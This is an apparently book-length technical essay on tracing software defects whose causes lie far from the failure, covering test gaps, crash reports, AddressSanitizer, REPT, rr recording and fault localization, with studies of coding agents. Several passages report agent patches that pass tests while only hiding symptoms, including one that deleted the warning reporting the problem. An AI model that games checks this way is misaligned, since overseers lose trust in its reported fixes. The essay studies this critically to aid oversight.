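Test coverage did not predict which fixes worked. Eight of the ten fixes whose tests ran every performance-relevant changed line failed to deliver the promised gain, compared with four of the other 20. Qi and colleagues explain that the fully covered fixes were mostly tiny edits whose gains were easily lost, so coverage probably didn't cause the failures. They also chose fixes that were practical to run in isolation, which favours small changes, so nine failures in 30 may be higher than the general rate.

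### Audits of patches that passed

Several audits have examined agents' patches that passed a benchmark's tests, most often those of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break behaviour that other files test and still count as correct. In one case from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, an agent's patch passed although it didn't raise an exception correctly where the human fix did.

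Even a project's full test suite can pass wrong code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human commits in open-source projects with versions by language models, ran the projects' own tests, and inspected the results by hand for 212 commits. Wrong versions could pass because the suites didn't test the relevant behaviour. The models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind current ones, but making fewer mistakes doesn't fill the gaps in a project's tests.

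The evaluation organisation METR found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had once merged them all. METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness.

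That half includes patches that failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but also patches that the maintainers rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so it isn't a defect rate. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The security study by Wang, Basque and colleagues still provides the better estimate for wrong fixes, nearly one in five.

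### Can longer and more varied tests close the gap?

Most of these results concern short tests with hand-picked examples, but other kinds of test can cover more cases. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs, looking for one that breaks it. For the wholesaler, the rule might be that every new order's price reflects the current discount in the database, and the tool would generate random sequences of orders and withdrawals.

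This would find the cache defect almost at once. Suppose each test starts with a customer who has a discount and an empty cache, then runs ten steps, each equally likely to be an order or a withdrawal. The defect shows if the first step is an order, which fills the cache, and a later withdrawal has an order after it. The first step is an order half the time, and only ten of the 512 possible sequences for the other nine steps have no withdrawal followed by an order. Each sequence therefore has a 0.5 × 502/512, or about 0.49, chance of exposing the defect, and ten random sequences have a chance above 99.8%. Many such tools then shorten the failing sequence, here to order, withdrawal, order, which comes close to a diagnosis.

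But somebody must include withdrawals among the possible steps, and an agent that forgot them when it wrote the cache may well forget them again when it writes the test.

There is little direct evidence on how much these methods improve agents' code, but Qi and colleagues provide some for a closely related method. Their generated tests ran the code from before and after each fix on the same inputs and compared the outputs. The old code supplied the expected answers, so the tests didn't rely on the agent's understanding. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes, and for ten of these the difference was intended or harmless. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs within the function's intended use. The agents' own tests contained none of these inputs.

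This is strong evidence that testing with more varied inputs finds defects that agents' own tests miss, at least for changes meant to preserve behaviour. The discount cache was such a change, so the old pricing code could have served as the reference. A new feature has no old version to compare with, so someone has to work out the right answers independently.

Testing the whole system also helps, because data then passes through code that the agent didn't write. In *TinyMonOS*, system tests caught a mistake in how the agent's assembler stored 64-bit numbers, which its smaller tests had missed. To cover longer periods, a simulation can replace the real clock with one that the test controls, so that months of orders, withdrawals and invoices take minutes. Some defects, such as slow memory leaks, may need a test that runs for days of real time, which is too slow to repeat for every pull request.

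Simulating a quarter at the wholesaler, including one withdrawal, could have produced the day-70 error before the merge. This would have eliminated the delay, but the error would still have appeared far from its cause in the code.

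## How much does a crash report reveal about the cause?

When tests miss a defect, the next evidence of it is often a crash. A crash report typically contains a stack trace, the contents of the processor's registers (the few values it was working on) and a memory dump (a snapshot of some or all of the program's memory). These all describe the program at the moment it crashed, so an investigator has to work out how it reached that state.

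A stack trace lists only the functions that had not yet returned when the program crashed. When one function calls another, the program sets aside a block of memory, called a frame, to hold the new function's variables and the point where the caller should resume. When the function returns, the program releases the frame, and later calls overwrite it. The trace is built from the frames still in use, so it omits any function that has returned, even one that did so a microsecond before the crash. This is why the pricing function was missing from the day-70 trace.

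The memory dump may still contain the bad value. If the wholesaler's pricing and invoicing code ran in the same process, a dump from day 70 would include the stale 10% discount in the cache. But it would also include millions of correct values, and nothing in it would show that the discount was stale or that somebody had withdrawn it on day 40.

Two studies suggest how often the stack trace leaves out the cause. *REPT* (Cui, Ge and colleagues, 2018) examined 16 bugs in widely used programs such as Chrome, Apache and Python. The defect was in a function still on the failing stack in only six of them, and in a different thread in four. *KAGENT* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Only 104 of 255 crashes had a stack trace that included every function developers later changed.

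The kernel reports were much better at identifying the right file. Developers fixed 236 bugs by changing a single file each, and the crash report mentioned that file for 207 of them. The kernel has more than 50,000 files, so this greatly narrows the search.

### How far back the cause lies

Narayanasamy, Pokam and Calder (2005), in *BugNet*, measured run-time latency for 18 known bugs in open-source programs. They counted the instructions from the last time the program ran the faulty code, as identified by the later fix, to the crash. These six cover the full range:

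| Program | Mistake | Instructions before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| tidy | Memory corruption | 13 |
| python | An arithmetic result overflows a buffer | 92 |
| gzip | A long file name overflows a variable | 32,209 |
| napster | An outdated pointer corrupts memory | 189,391 |
| xv | A long file name overflows a buffer | 7,543,600 |
| ghostscript | An outdated pointer corrupts memory | 18,030,519 |

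The median gap between cause and crash for all 18 was about 25,000 instructions, and 15 were under 200,000. At a billion instructions per second, the median is about 25 microseconds and the longest is 18 milliseconds. These crashes were almost immediate compared with the discount cache failure, where the wrong state lasted 30 days.

Server bugs also tend to need few inputs to trigger them. In *An Empirical Study of Reported Bugs in Server Software*, Sahoo, Criswell and Adve (2009) examined randomly selected bug reports for six server programs. Running the same inputs again reliably reproduced nearly 82% of the symptoms. In nearly 77% of cases, a single request was enough to trigger the bug once a session was open. The discount cache bug is in the minority because it needs an order, a withdrawal and another order before any price is wrong.

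This is fairly strong evidence that many failures occur close to their causes at run time, though both samples probably favour short distances. People are more likely to report and fix bugs they can reproduce. Narayanasamy and colleagues also studied crashes. They note that their system can't capture bugs that only produce incorrect results, because it has no signal for when to stop recording, and these bugs are the most likely to go unnoticed for weeks.

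A short run-time latency also makes old defects easier to find. If faulty code sits unused in a project for two years and then crashes the program 13 instructions after it runs, an overseer may be able to locate the fault directly from the crash report.

A faulty function can return and leave the stack before the crash, even when the crash comes soon after. For 11 single-threaded bugs, Cui and colleagues report the number of instructions between the defect and the crash, and whether the defect was still on the stack. The median distance was about 860 instructions for the six defects on the stack and 44,000 for the five that weren't. But one of those five, in the remote-login program PuTTY, was only 677 instructions from the crash.

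### Stopping at the first bad access

Some of the longest distances between a crash and its cause come from memory corruption. C and C++ don't stop a program from writing past the end of an array. The write changes whatever is stored next to the array, and the program keeps running until some other function uses the damaged data.

*AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) introduced a tool of the same name that stops a program at a bad memory write. The compiler inserts a check before memory accesses, and a runtime library tracks which memory the program may use.

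The library keeps this information in a separate region called shadow memory, with one shadow byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. The check finds the right shadow byte by dividing the address by eight and adding a fixed offset (Vyukov, 2013). A value of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, and a value from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the first. Other values mark memory that is off limits and record why. In a sample report in Felicijan's *Using Address Sanitizer with clang*, the shadow bytes 00 and 02 represent a ten-byte block, and "fa" marks the padding on either side.

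Without this padding, called a redzone, two blocks might sit side by side, and a write just past the end of one would land in the other, where the program is allowed to write. A redzone between them makes the write land in forbidden memory, which stops the program.

In Eisenstadt's Wednesday bug, a system routine wrote twelve bytes into a space of eight. AddressSanitizer would mark the eight bytes as addressable with a 00 and put a redzone after them. If the write were checked, the program would stop at the ninth byte on any day, including Wednesdays, when the program appeared to work. But AddressSanitizer covers code that the team compiles with it and common library functions that it replaces with checked versions, so it could miss a write by some other system routine.

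Another common mistake is to free a block of memory (hand it back for reuse) and then keep using the old pointer to it. The program may soon give the same block to another function. A write through the old pointer then corrupts that function's data, and the function crashes although its own code is correct.

AddressSanitizer marks freed memory as forbidden and holds it in a queue before allowing its reuse. If the program uses the old pointer during that time, the program stops at once. AddressSanitizer also saves a stack trace whenever the program allocates or frees memory. The report can therefore show where the program allocated and freed the block, as Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) explains, as well as where the bad access happened. These traces include functions that returned long before the crash, which an ordinary stack trace can't show.

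The quarantine has limited space, so a freed block eventually leaves it, and using the old pointer can then go undetected. A write far past the end of an array can also go undetected if it skips the redzone and lands in another valid block.

AddressSanitizer also slows programs down. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73%, and LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation gives 2x as typical. Teams therefore run the tool mostly in testing, where it catches a defect only if a test triggers it. It has still been worthwhile in large C++ projects, and by 2012 it had found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser.

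Eisenstadt's simulation took three hours to crash. With a 2x slowdown, each run would take about six hours, instead of the thirty or more needed with the tools of the time. The report would show the bad array write, but the programmer would still have to work out that a counter had wrapped round to a negative number.

The first bad access can also come long after the mistake. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, Chrome checked whether a selected area fitted inside an image, but the sum in the check overflowed, so the check passed. Chrome crashed more than 500,000 instructions later, when it tried to read a pixel outside the image. A memory checker would not have reported an error until that read.

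AddressSanitizer wouldn't detect the wholesaler's defect at all. The pricing code reads 10% from memory that it has every right to read, and the value looks like a perfectly normal discount. (Timing mistakes between threads need a different tool, a race detector.)

### Assertions and invariants

To detect a wrong discount, the program needs a check that compares it with the correct one. A programmer can write this check as an assertion, a condition in the code that stops the program or reports an error if it is false. An invariant is a condition that should stay true throughout a run, such as "every cached discount equals the one in the database". An assertion can test an invariant wherever the programmer thinks to put one.

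The wholesaler's invoicing check works like an assertion that runs a month too late. The same comparison in the pricing code would fail on the first order after the withdrawal, but it would also require the database lookup that the cache was meant to avoid.

A compromise is to check a random 1% of orders, which keeps 99% of the saving. If the customer places 60 orders between the withdrawal and the invoice, the chance of catching the error in time is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The chance would be higher if several customers were affected. This seems worthwhile for a value that a program uses often, provided somebody realises it can go stale.

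Tools can also infer likely invariants, conditions that should always hold, from successful runs. *A novel invariants-based approach for automated software fault localization* (Sahoo, 2013), the dissertation that includes the server-bug study of 266 reports, tested a method of this kind. The method ran the program on working inputs similar to the one that failed and recorded conditions that held every time. Any condition that the failing run broke marked a possible cause. The method then traced backwards through the values the failure depended on and discarded places that couldn't have influenced it. For 12 of 13 bugs in three servers and a compiler, this left between 5 and 28 places to examine, in programs of up to hundreds of thousands of lines.

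A person or an agent can read a list that short. But the method needs a failure that someone can already reproduce, and it finds only values that look unusual. If discounts normally range from 0% to 15%, a tool might learn that range as an invariant and so fail to flag a stale discount of 10%.

### Working backwards from a crash

Checks have to be in place before the failure, but if a program crashes without them, engineers can sometimes reconstruct its last moments from the memory dump. REPT, which Cui and colleagues built at Microsoft, does this using Intel Processor Trace, a hardware feature that records which instructions a program executes as it runs, but not the values they use. The overhead is below 2% for a range of programs. After a crash, REPT combines the recorded path with the final values in the dump to infer earlier values.

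Suppose the last three instructions set b to 1, added b to a, and set b to 0, and the dump contains a = 3 and b = 0. Working backwards, REPT can't undo the addition, because the last instruction erased the value of b that was added. So it works forwards from the first instruction, which gives b = 1, then backwards again to get a = 3 − 1 = 2 before the addition. It repeats these passes until it recovers no new values. It can't recover the value b had before the first instruction.

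Real programs also write to memory addresses that REPT hasn't worked out yet. It assumes that such a write changed nothing, and corrects its inferences if they later contradict each other.

On the bugs where Cui and colleagues could compare REPT's results with a full recording, it correctly recovered an average of 92% of the register values that instructions used between the defect and the crash. For single-threaded bugs, the share ranged from 72% to over 99%. At most about 3% were wrong, and REPT marked the rest as unknown. In a Python bug with 511,289 instructions between the defect and the crash, 76% were correct. REPT recovered the variables that mattered for the fix in 14 of the 16 bugs, and its analysis took less than 20 seconds each time.

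Cui and colleagues also report that Microsoft developers used REPT to fix a crash in the Edge browser within minutes. The bug had gone unfixed for almost two years because they couldn't reproduce it. *Reverse Debugging of Kernel Failures in Deployed Systems* (Ge, Niu and Cui, 2020) later extended the approach to crashes in the operating system's kernel.

O'Callahan (2018), in *Comments on "REPT"*, thought that everyone should save this kind of trace with crash dumps, but worried about showing developers values that might be wrong. The same concern applies to agents, because an agent that takes one wrong value as fact could build a whole diagnosis on it. A tool should at least mark which values are certain and which are guesses. O'Callahan also noted that the REPT paper doesn't explain how its bugs were selected, beyond aiming for variety, so its success rate of 14 in 16 may overstate how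 well REPT works.

REPT keeps only the most recent part of the path. In one of the two failures, a deadlock in LibreOffice, an endless loop had filled the buffer and overwritten everything useful. A bigger buffer wouldn't fully solve this, because accuracy generally falls as the trace gets longer. The longest traces in the accuracy tests had a million instructions, or about a millisecond at the rate used above. That is long enough for 15 of the 18 crashes that Narayanasamy and colleagues measured, but not for a discount that went stale 30 days earlier. A complete recording of the run avoids the guesswork, but adds more overhead while the program runs.

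### Can agents repair crashes from the report?

The most direct evidence comes from tests of KAGENT, a repair agent that Mathai and colleagues built. They ran it on 279 kernel crashes found by Syzkaller, a fuzzer that sends the kernel large numbers of generated system calls. The crash reports are raw machine output with no human description of the problem. Each crash came with a program that triggers it, and a repair counted as successful if that program no longer crashed the kernel. The agent proposed explanations, wrote patches and tested them, with up to 16 attempts per crash.

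Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent KAGENT resolved 54.5% of the crashes when it had to find the faulty file from the report, and 64.8% when the researchers told it which files to change. For single-file bugs whose report mentioned the right file, being told made almost no difference (143 repairs against 142). Of the 43 crashes whose fix was spread across several files, the agent repaired only 10 from the report, though it could repair at least 27 when it knew the files.

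In one of the easier cases, a driver for Wacom drawing tablets computed a packet length of zero and passed it down through several function calls, until a function that rounds up sizes failed on it. The calls leading from the zero to the failure had not yet returned, so the stack trace contained the whole path. KAGENT correctly identified the zero as the likely cause and made the driver reject it. The developers' fix rejected it one function earlier.

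The researchers also gave the agent a record of functions that had run before the crash, including those that had already returned. The full record averaged about 2,400 entries, too many for the models they used, so they kept only the part around the crash, about 12 entries on average. In one memory leak, the stack trace contained the function that had allocated the memory. The shortened record also contained the function that should have freed it, where the fix belonged.

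With these records, and with the right file given, the average number of repairs rose from about 162 to 177 of 255, a 9% improvement. Nearly all of the improvement came from bugs in larger files, where there was more code to search. The shortened records included every function that developers later changed in only 127 cases, compared with 104 for the stack trace alone. Even the full records did so in only 137. Yet the agent's prompt stated that the listed functions "DEFINITELY" contained the buggy code, which may have led the agent away from the cause in some of the cases where the list was incomplete.

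Stopping a crash is also a weak test of a repair. Mathai and colleagues compared 79 of the agent's successful patches with the developers' fixes. They judged 26 to be equivalent and another 12 to address the root cause in a different or incomplete way. The other 41, just over half, stopped the crash by changing or removing something the kernel was supposed to do. Wang, Basque and colleagues found a much lower share of symptom fixes, nearly one in five, among patches that had passed three automatic checks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the kernel patches had to pass only one check and the two groups of raters used different criteria.

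One of the 41 patches deleted the warning that had reported the problem, whereas the developers had added the missing case to the code. Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro can probably repair more of these crashes properly, but a test that checks only whether the crash has stopped would accept either kind of patch. Patches that remove or loosen an assertion, a warning or a sanitizer check are easy to detect automatically, so an overseer can at least have a person review them.

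## Can recording and replaying a run lead back to the cause?

Record and replay avoids the guesswork that REPT relies on. A tool captures one run of a program so that a developer or an agent can repeat it exactly, as often as they like, and examine any moment in it.

### How rr repeats a run

A processor given the same instructions and data nearly always does the same thing, so a recorder needs to save only what might differ on the next run. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how the free Linux tool rr does this. The tool saves the results of system calls (the program's requests to the operating system, such as reading a file or getting the time), the signals that interrupt the program, and the points at which execution switches from one thread to another.

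During replay, rr runs the program's instructions again but supplies the saved results instead of calling the operating system. If the program read "10%" from a file during recording, rr puts "10%" in the same place in memory, even if somebody has since deleted the file. Memory contents and addresses are the same in every replay.

During replay, signals and thread switches have to occur at the same instruction as in the recording. rr finds that instruction by counting completed conditional branches and comparing the registers with their recorded values. Threads on separate cores could write to the same memory in an unpredictable order, so rr runs only one thread at a time.

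O'Callahan and colleagues measured the cost on five workloads. A slowdown of 1.5× means that a ten-minute run takes fifteen.

| Workload | Slowdown when recording | Slowdown when replaying | Compressed data per second of normal running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 15,200 files | 1.49× | 0.72× | 19.03 MB |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49× | 1.01× | 0.79 MB |
| Network test of the Samba file server | 1.57× | 1.23× | 6.85 MB |
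| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79× | 1.56× | 0.08 MB |
| Building a large program on several cores | 7.85× | 11.93× | 15.82 MB |

Replay can be faster than the original run because system calls do less work during replay. The build was slow mainly because it normally uses several cores, and restricting it to one made it 3.36 times slower even without recording. It also started 2,430 processes, most of them too short-lived to benefit from rr's optimisations. These slowdowns are reasonable for a test run, but much less so for a server that keeps many cores busy.

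### Running backwards from a bad value

While replaying a run, rr can save checkpoints, which are copies of the program's state. Creating one typically takes less than ten milliseconds. rr simulates running backwards by restoring an earlier checkpoint and replaying forwards to the moment the developer wants to see.

Running a replay in reverse is most useful with a watchpoint, which makes the debugger stop whenever a chosen location in memory changes. The rr project gives an example from Firefox. A developer stops the replay in the code that draws a page and sees that an element's width is 12,000, which is wrong. The developer sets a watchpoint on that width and runs the replay in reverse. rr stops at the line that changed the value from 11,220 to 12,000, in a function that stored a new rectangle for the element.

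At that moment the program's whole earlier state is available again, including the stack trace. The developer can see which function passed in the bad rectangle, set another watchpoint on the value it came from, and repeat. Each step goes from a wrong value to the write that produced it, however many functions have returned in between.

Eisenstadt's informant, whose simulation crashed after three hours, could have used this method. At a slowdown of 1.5×, recording the crash would have taken about four and a half hours. A watchpoint on the damaged memory would have led back to the array write, and a second, on the array index, would have led to the moment the counter wrapped round to a negative number. The programmer would have had to replay the run once to reach the crash, but could have investigated later questions from a nearby checkpoint.

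Agents can do the same with the adapter *rr-mcp*, which lets them set watchpoints in rr, run backwards and save checkpoints. An overseer can also use the recording to check the agent's diagnosis. If the agent claims that a particular write produced the bad value, the overseer can replay the run and see whether it did.

### A stale cache in mruby

A security bug (CVE-2022-1286) in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language, closely resembles the wholesaler's discount cache case. The interpreter caches methods it has recently looked up. When a Ruby program removed a method, a function in the file class.c deleted it from the class's table but didn't clear the cached copy. A later call used the stale entry, and the interpreter crashed in another file, vm.c.

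The function that removed the method doesn't appear in the crash report because it had already returned. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this bug to explain the need for a repair agent that can examine a running program. An earlier agent, PatchAgent, could read the code and the crash report but not inspect the program's state, and its developers had listed this bug as one it couldn't fix.

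DebugHarness stopped the program just before the faulty call and found that the method about to run had come from the cache. It then used watchpoints to follow the cached reference backwards and traced the problem to a missing call that should have cleared the cache.

That last step takes more than a watchpoint, because a watchpoint finds writes and the defect here is a missing write. Running backwards from the stale entry leads to the moment when the interpreter filled the cache, when the entry was still correct. The investigator then has to ask what changed afterwards. A second watchpoint, on the class's method table, would stop at the removal, but somebody still has to notice that the code there should also clear the cache.

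### Do recordings help agents repair more bugs?

Sun and colleagues tested DebugHarness on 200 security bugs in C and C++ programs from a benchmark called SEC-bench. Each bug came with an input that triggers the crash. The agent could use the debugger GDB, rr for running the program backwards, and pwndbg for inspecting the heap (the memory a program allocates as it runs). It also received advice for each type of crash. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it repaired 179 bugs (89.5%) at an average cost of nine cents each.

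With GDB alone it repaired 164 of 200 (82.0%), and with no debugger 154 (77.0%). The advanced tools therefore added 7.5 percentage points, but the GDB-only variant lacked both pwndbg and rr, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from running the program backwards. The evidence that an ordinary debugger helps is weaker, because a gap of ten repairs in 200 could easily be chance (p is about 0.2 under the chi-squared test that Sun and colleagues use for their other comparisons).

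DebugHarness kept much of its lead over older tools when it ran without a debugger. PatchAgent, using the same model, had repaired 57.5% of a sample of 80 bugs from the same benchmark, and DebugHarness without a debugger did almost 20 percentage points better. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the advice in DebugHarness's prompt.

Recordings should help most when there is a gap between the mistake and the crash. Use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses an old pointer to freed memory, are a good test. Without the advanced tools, the repair rate for these bugs fell from 86.7% to 70.6%. That fits the expectation, but the percentages match 13 of 15 and 12 of 17, so the samples are probably small and the drop may reflect only a few bugs.

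The version without a debugger repaired five bugs that no other version did. In most of them, the compiler had rearranged the program to make it faster, so the debugger gave inaccurate or no information about variables and line numbers. An agent that trusts inaccurate debugger output can do worse than one that only reads the code.

DebugHarness accepts a patch if the program compiles, the original input no longer crashes it and the functional tests pass. Earlier results on symptom fixes suggest that this is a weak test of whether a patch fixes the root cause. *P2Patch* (2026) had an agent attack each patch after it had been accepted. Across 101 security bugs, the agent bypassed accepted patches in 41% of runs.

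Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, examined SEC-bench itself. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 SEC-bench tasks without a special debugging harness, which leaves almost no room for better tools to raise the score. But in 92 of those tasks, the developers had fixed a function that wasn't in the crash's stack trace. For 64% of these, the agent's patch changed a function in the stack trace and still passed. Some of those patches may be sound, but many probably just block the crash. About a quarter of the patches from three agents were also so close to the developers' own that the models may have remembered them from training.

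In another mruby bug, CVE-2022-1276, the agent patched the crash site and left the cause in place. The interpreter passes up to 14 arguments to a method separately and packs 15 or more into an array. A mistake in mruby's compiler left 15 arguments unpacked, so the code that ran the method treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have. The agent added a check there that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines with the same problem could still crash. If the first argument happened to be a real array, the patched program carried on with the wrong arguments and gave a wrong answer without any error.

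In principle, if a recording covers both compilation and execution, a watchpoint on the faulty instruction could lead back to the part of the compiler that wrote it.

Shen and colleagues built a harder benchmark from 213 bugs whose fixes lie outside the crash's stack trace. They tested each patch with further crashing inputs, compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's unit tests. Codex stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the full pass rate to only 61.5%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement on distant causes, but the study didn't test whether recordings would help.

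### Vendors' trials and independent tests

The most impressive results for agents with recordings come from companies that sell recording tools. One of them is Undo, whose engineer Barisione describes a trial on a single bug in the debugger GDB in *We Let AI Debug a GDB Crash*. GDB had saved a pointer to a temporary object that captured its output. The object was destroyed when a function returned, and GDB crashed later, when a user turned logging off and GDB tried to use the old pointer.

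Given a recording, Claude Code and Codex both found the cause on their first attempt, and did so again when Barisione repeated the trial. Without a recording, they were allowed to add logging, recompile and rerun GDB, but neither fully explained the bug on its first attempt. Claude Code's first patch skipped saving any pointer whose address looked as if it belonged to a temporary object, which hid the symptom but left the bug unexplained. Claude Code found the right explanation on its fourth attempt, after several hints. This cost $7.96, compared with $1.21 with the recording.

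The trial shows how an agent can follow a pointer back through a recording, but it is weak evidence of how much recordings help in general. Barisione chose the bug, both models date from 2025, and Codex came close to the right answer without a recording. The bug also failed the same way every time, so the trial didn't cover intermittent failures, for which a recording should matter most.

Hackett, in *Web Debug Bench*, reports a larger trial for Replay, a company that records web applications. The task was to explain test failures in web apps that agents had built, so the bugs are at least relevant to overseeing coding agents. Claude Code scored 76% with a recording and 61% without one, while Codex scored 68% without one.

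The benchmark started with 432 problems, but Hackett removed 255 that every agent solved consistently. If those are counted as solved by both versions of Claude Code, the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about six. An agent using Replay's own tool also wrote the answer key. If that agent misread a recording, another agent with the same tool might make the same mistake and get credit for it. Language models checked the answer key and helped mark the answers, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

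Independent studies of live debuggers are less encouraging. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) tested three models on locating faults in original and altered programs. On the altered programs, agents that could choose their tools used the debugger in at most 6.2% of attempts, and mostly read the code or ran small experiments instead. Access to the tools raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for one model and 1.3 for another, and encouraging agents to use the debugger added at most 0.6 more. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) gave agents a live debugger in place of a command-line shell. They did worse than agents with the shell, and the debugger didn't lead them to solve different problems.

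One reason may be that debuggers were designed for people. Each command gives an agent little information but requires a full call to the model. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used 29 debugger commands on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy without making clear progress. The paper's alternative records the arguments of a single function call, the lines it ran, the values each line changed and the result. Adding this to two existing agents increased the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%.

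Those agents used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a current model may gain less. Still, the result suggests that the form of a recording matters. An agent probably does better with a summary of a function call than with a million instructions to step through.

None of these independent studies tests recordings where they are most needed, which is when each run takes three hours or nobody knows how to reproduce the failure. An agent that can rerun a program in a second can just add a print statement and try again. The best evidence for slow or hard-to-reproduce failures is still DebugHarness. Its developers don't sell a recorder, but they were testing their own system, and they used crashes they could trigger at will.

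### What has to be on the recording

If the team at the wholesaler had recorded only the invoicing job on day 70, a watchpoint on the wrong price would have led back to the system call that read the order from the database, but no further. The pricing code had written that price days or weeks earlier, in a different run, and rr records the data that enters a program but not how that data was produced.

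The team would also need a recording of the pricing program. A recording that began on day 50 would show the program reading a stale 10% from the cache, but not the order that filled the cache or the withdrawal on day 40. To cover the period from the first wrong state to the failure, the recording would have to run for 30 days. At the rate of the Samba test, it would use about 18 terabytes. Replaying it would take up to 37 days, though probably much less, because replay skips the time a program spends waiting.

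So recording everything in case a defect appears months later is rarely practical, and it makes more sense to record tests. If the wholesaler's team recorded a simulated quarter and the invoicing check failed at the end, the recording would contain the whole history of the wrong price. Recording tests also suits agents, which already run them before they submit a change. But the recording only helps if the test triggers the defect.

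Intermittent failures pose a similar problem. A recording preserves rare timing only if the recorder is running when it occurs. If a test fails once in a hundred runs, a team would have to record about 300 runs for a 95% chance of capturing a failure. For a ten-minute test with a 1.5× slowdown, that is 75 hours of machine time. Nobody has to watch the runs, though, and a single captured failure can be studied indefinitely.

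Recording can also change how often the failure happens. Because rr runs one thread at a time, a data race shows up only if rr switches threads at the right point. Bugs that depend on different cores seeing writes in different orders can't occur under rr. The recorder also can't track changes that an unrecorded program makes to shared memory.

The developers of rr face distant failures in rr itself, because a small error in it can make a replay differ slightly from the original run, with no visible effect until much later. O'Callahan and colleagues therefore added many consistency checks to rr and left most of them on in the released version, so that rr stops as close as possible to the error.

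### Working from an incomplete recording

Many tools save time and space by recording only part of a run. In Java, for example, a tool may record the application's own code but skip the standard libraries, because programs call them constantly. If the application adds text to a string inside a list, the change happens in library code, so the recording doesn't show it. Running the program again with more recording may not help, since the program might behave differently.

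Pei, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as an Execution Estimator*, use a language model to fill these gaps. Their tool, RecovSlicing, looks for the step that last changed a variable with a suspicious value. It first writes a tiny program that makes the same library calls, then records that program's entire run. The model uses this recording as an example to infer what happened in the unrecorded parts of the real run.

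RecovSlicing correctly answered 80.3%, 91.1% and 98.3% of such questions on three benchmarks (8,300 questions in total). The best scores among existing tools were 39.0%, 82.0% and 59.9%. Adding RecovSlicing to a tool that locates the causes of regressions (features that have stopped working) let that tool find 16% more of those causes.

Those are large improvements, but tracing a distant cause usually takes several steps, and each can go wrong. If errors are independent, all five steps of a five-step trace are correct about 33% of the time at the lowest of these accuracies and 92% at the highest. An agent should therefore confirm an inferred write before editing any code, for instance by recording that part of the program in full if the failure can be repeated.

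Other tools record very little and search afterwards for a run that ends in the same way. This keeps the recording overhead low, but the failure in the reconstructed run may have a different cause. In *Debug Determinism* (2011), Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues proposed a standard for judging such tools. A replay system has debug determinism if it consistently reproduces the original failure and its root cause, even if other details of the run differ.

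In one example, a program adds 2 and 2 and prints 5. A replay tool that guarantees only the same output might produce a run in which the program adds 1 and 4. The output is still 5, but that is now the correct answer, so the replay doesn't show the bug. In another example, a server loses messages because of a data race. The tool might reconstruct a run in which a congested network loses them instead, and the developer would conclude that the program was fine.

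Zamfir and colleagues score a replay 0 if it doesn't reproduce the failure and 1 if it reproduces both the failure and the original cause. If it reproduces the failure through a different cause, the score is 1 divided by the number of possible causes. They applied this to Hypertable, a distributed database that lost thousands of rows when several clients loaded data at once. The database gave no error message at the time, and the loss appeared only when somebody later read the table. The cause was a race condition that stored rows on a server no longer responsible for them, but a server crash after the upload or a client running out of memory while reading could have produced the same symptom. A replay that reproduced the loss but not the race condition would therefore score one third.

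As a compromise, they propose recording in detail only the parts of a run likely to contain the cause. For Hypertable, they recorded the code that manages where data goes, which runs less often than the code that handles the data itself. The race was in the code they recorded, so they gave the method a score of 1, but they inferred this from the recording and didn't replay the run. The score is also based on a single bug whose cause they already knew.

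In general, nobody knows beforehand which part of a run to record. Zamfir and colleagues suggest starting a detailed recording when the program breaks an invariant, since something has probably gone wrong by then. For the discount cache, the only invariant check was in the invoicing module, so the recording would have started on day 70, a month after the cache went stale.

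## Can fault localization pick out a distant cause?

A recording lets someone trace a wrong value back through a run, but they have to choose which value to trace. Fault localization is meant to automate more of the search by ranking or narrowing down the parts of a program likely to hold the defect. Most of its methods, like FORECAST, can start only once someone can reproduce the failure.

### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

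The best-known method, spectrum-based localization, records which lines each test runs. It gives high scores to lines that failing tests run more often than passing ones. For any line, let f be the number of failing tests that run it and p the number of passing tests that do. F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. Two common formulas are:

- Tarantula: (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)
- Ochiai: f / √(F × (f + p))

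Both scores run from 0 to 1. Smytzek and colleagues illustrate the method with a short function that should return the middle one of three numbers. The line that returns the wrong number correctly gets the highest score. But a passing test also runs that line, with inputs for which it returns the right number, and the score doesn't show how the failing inputs differ.

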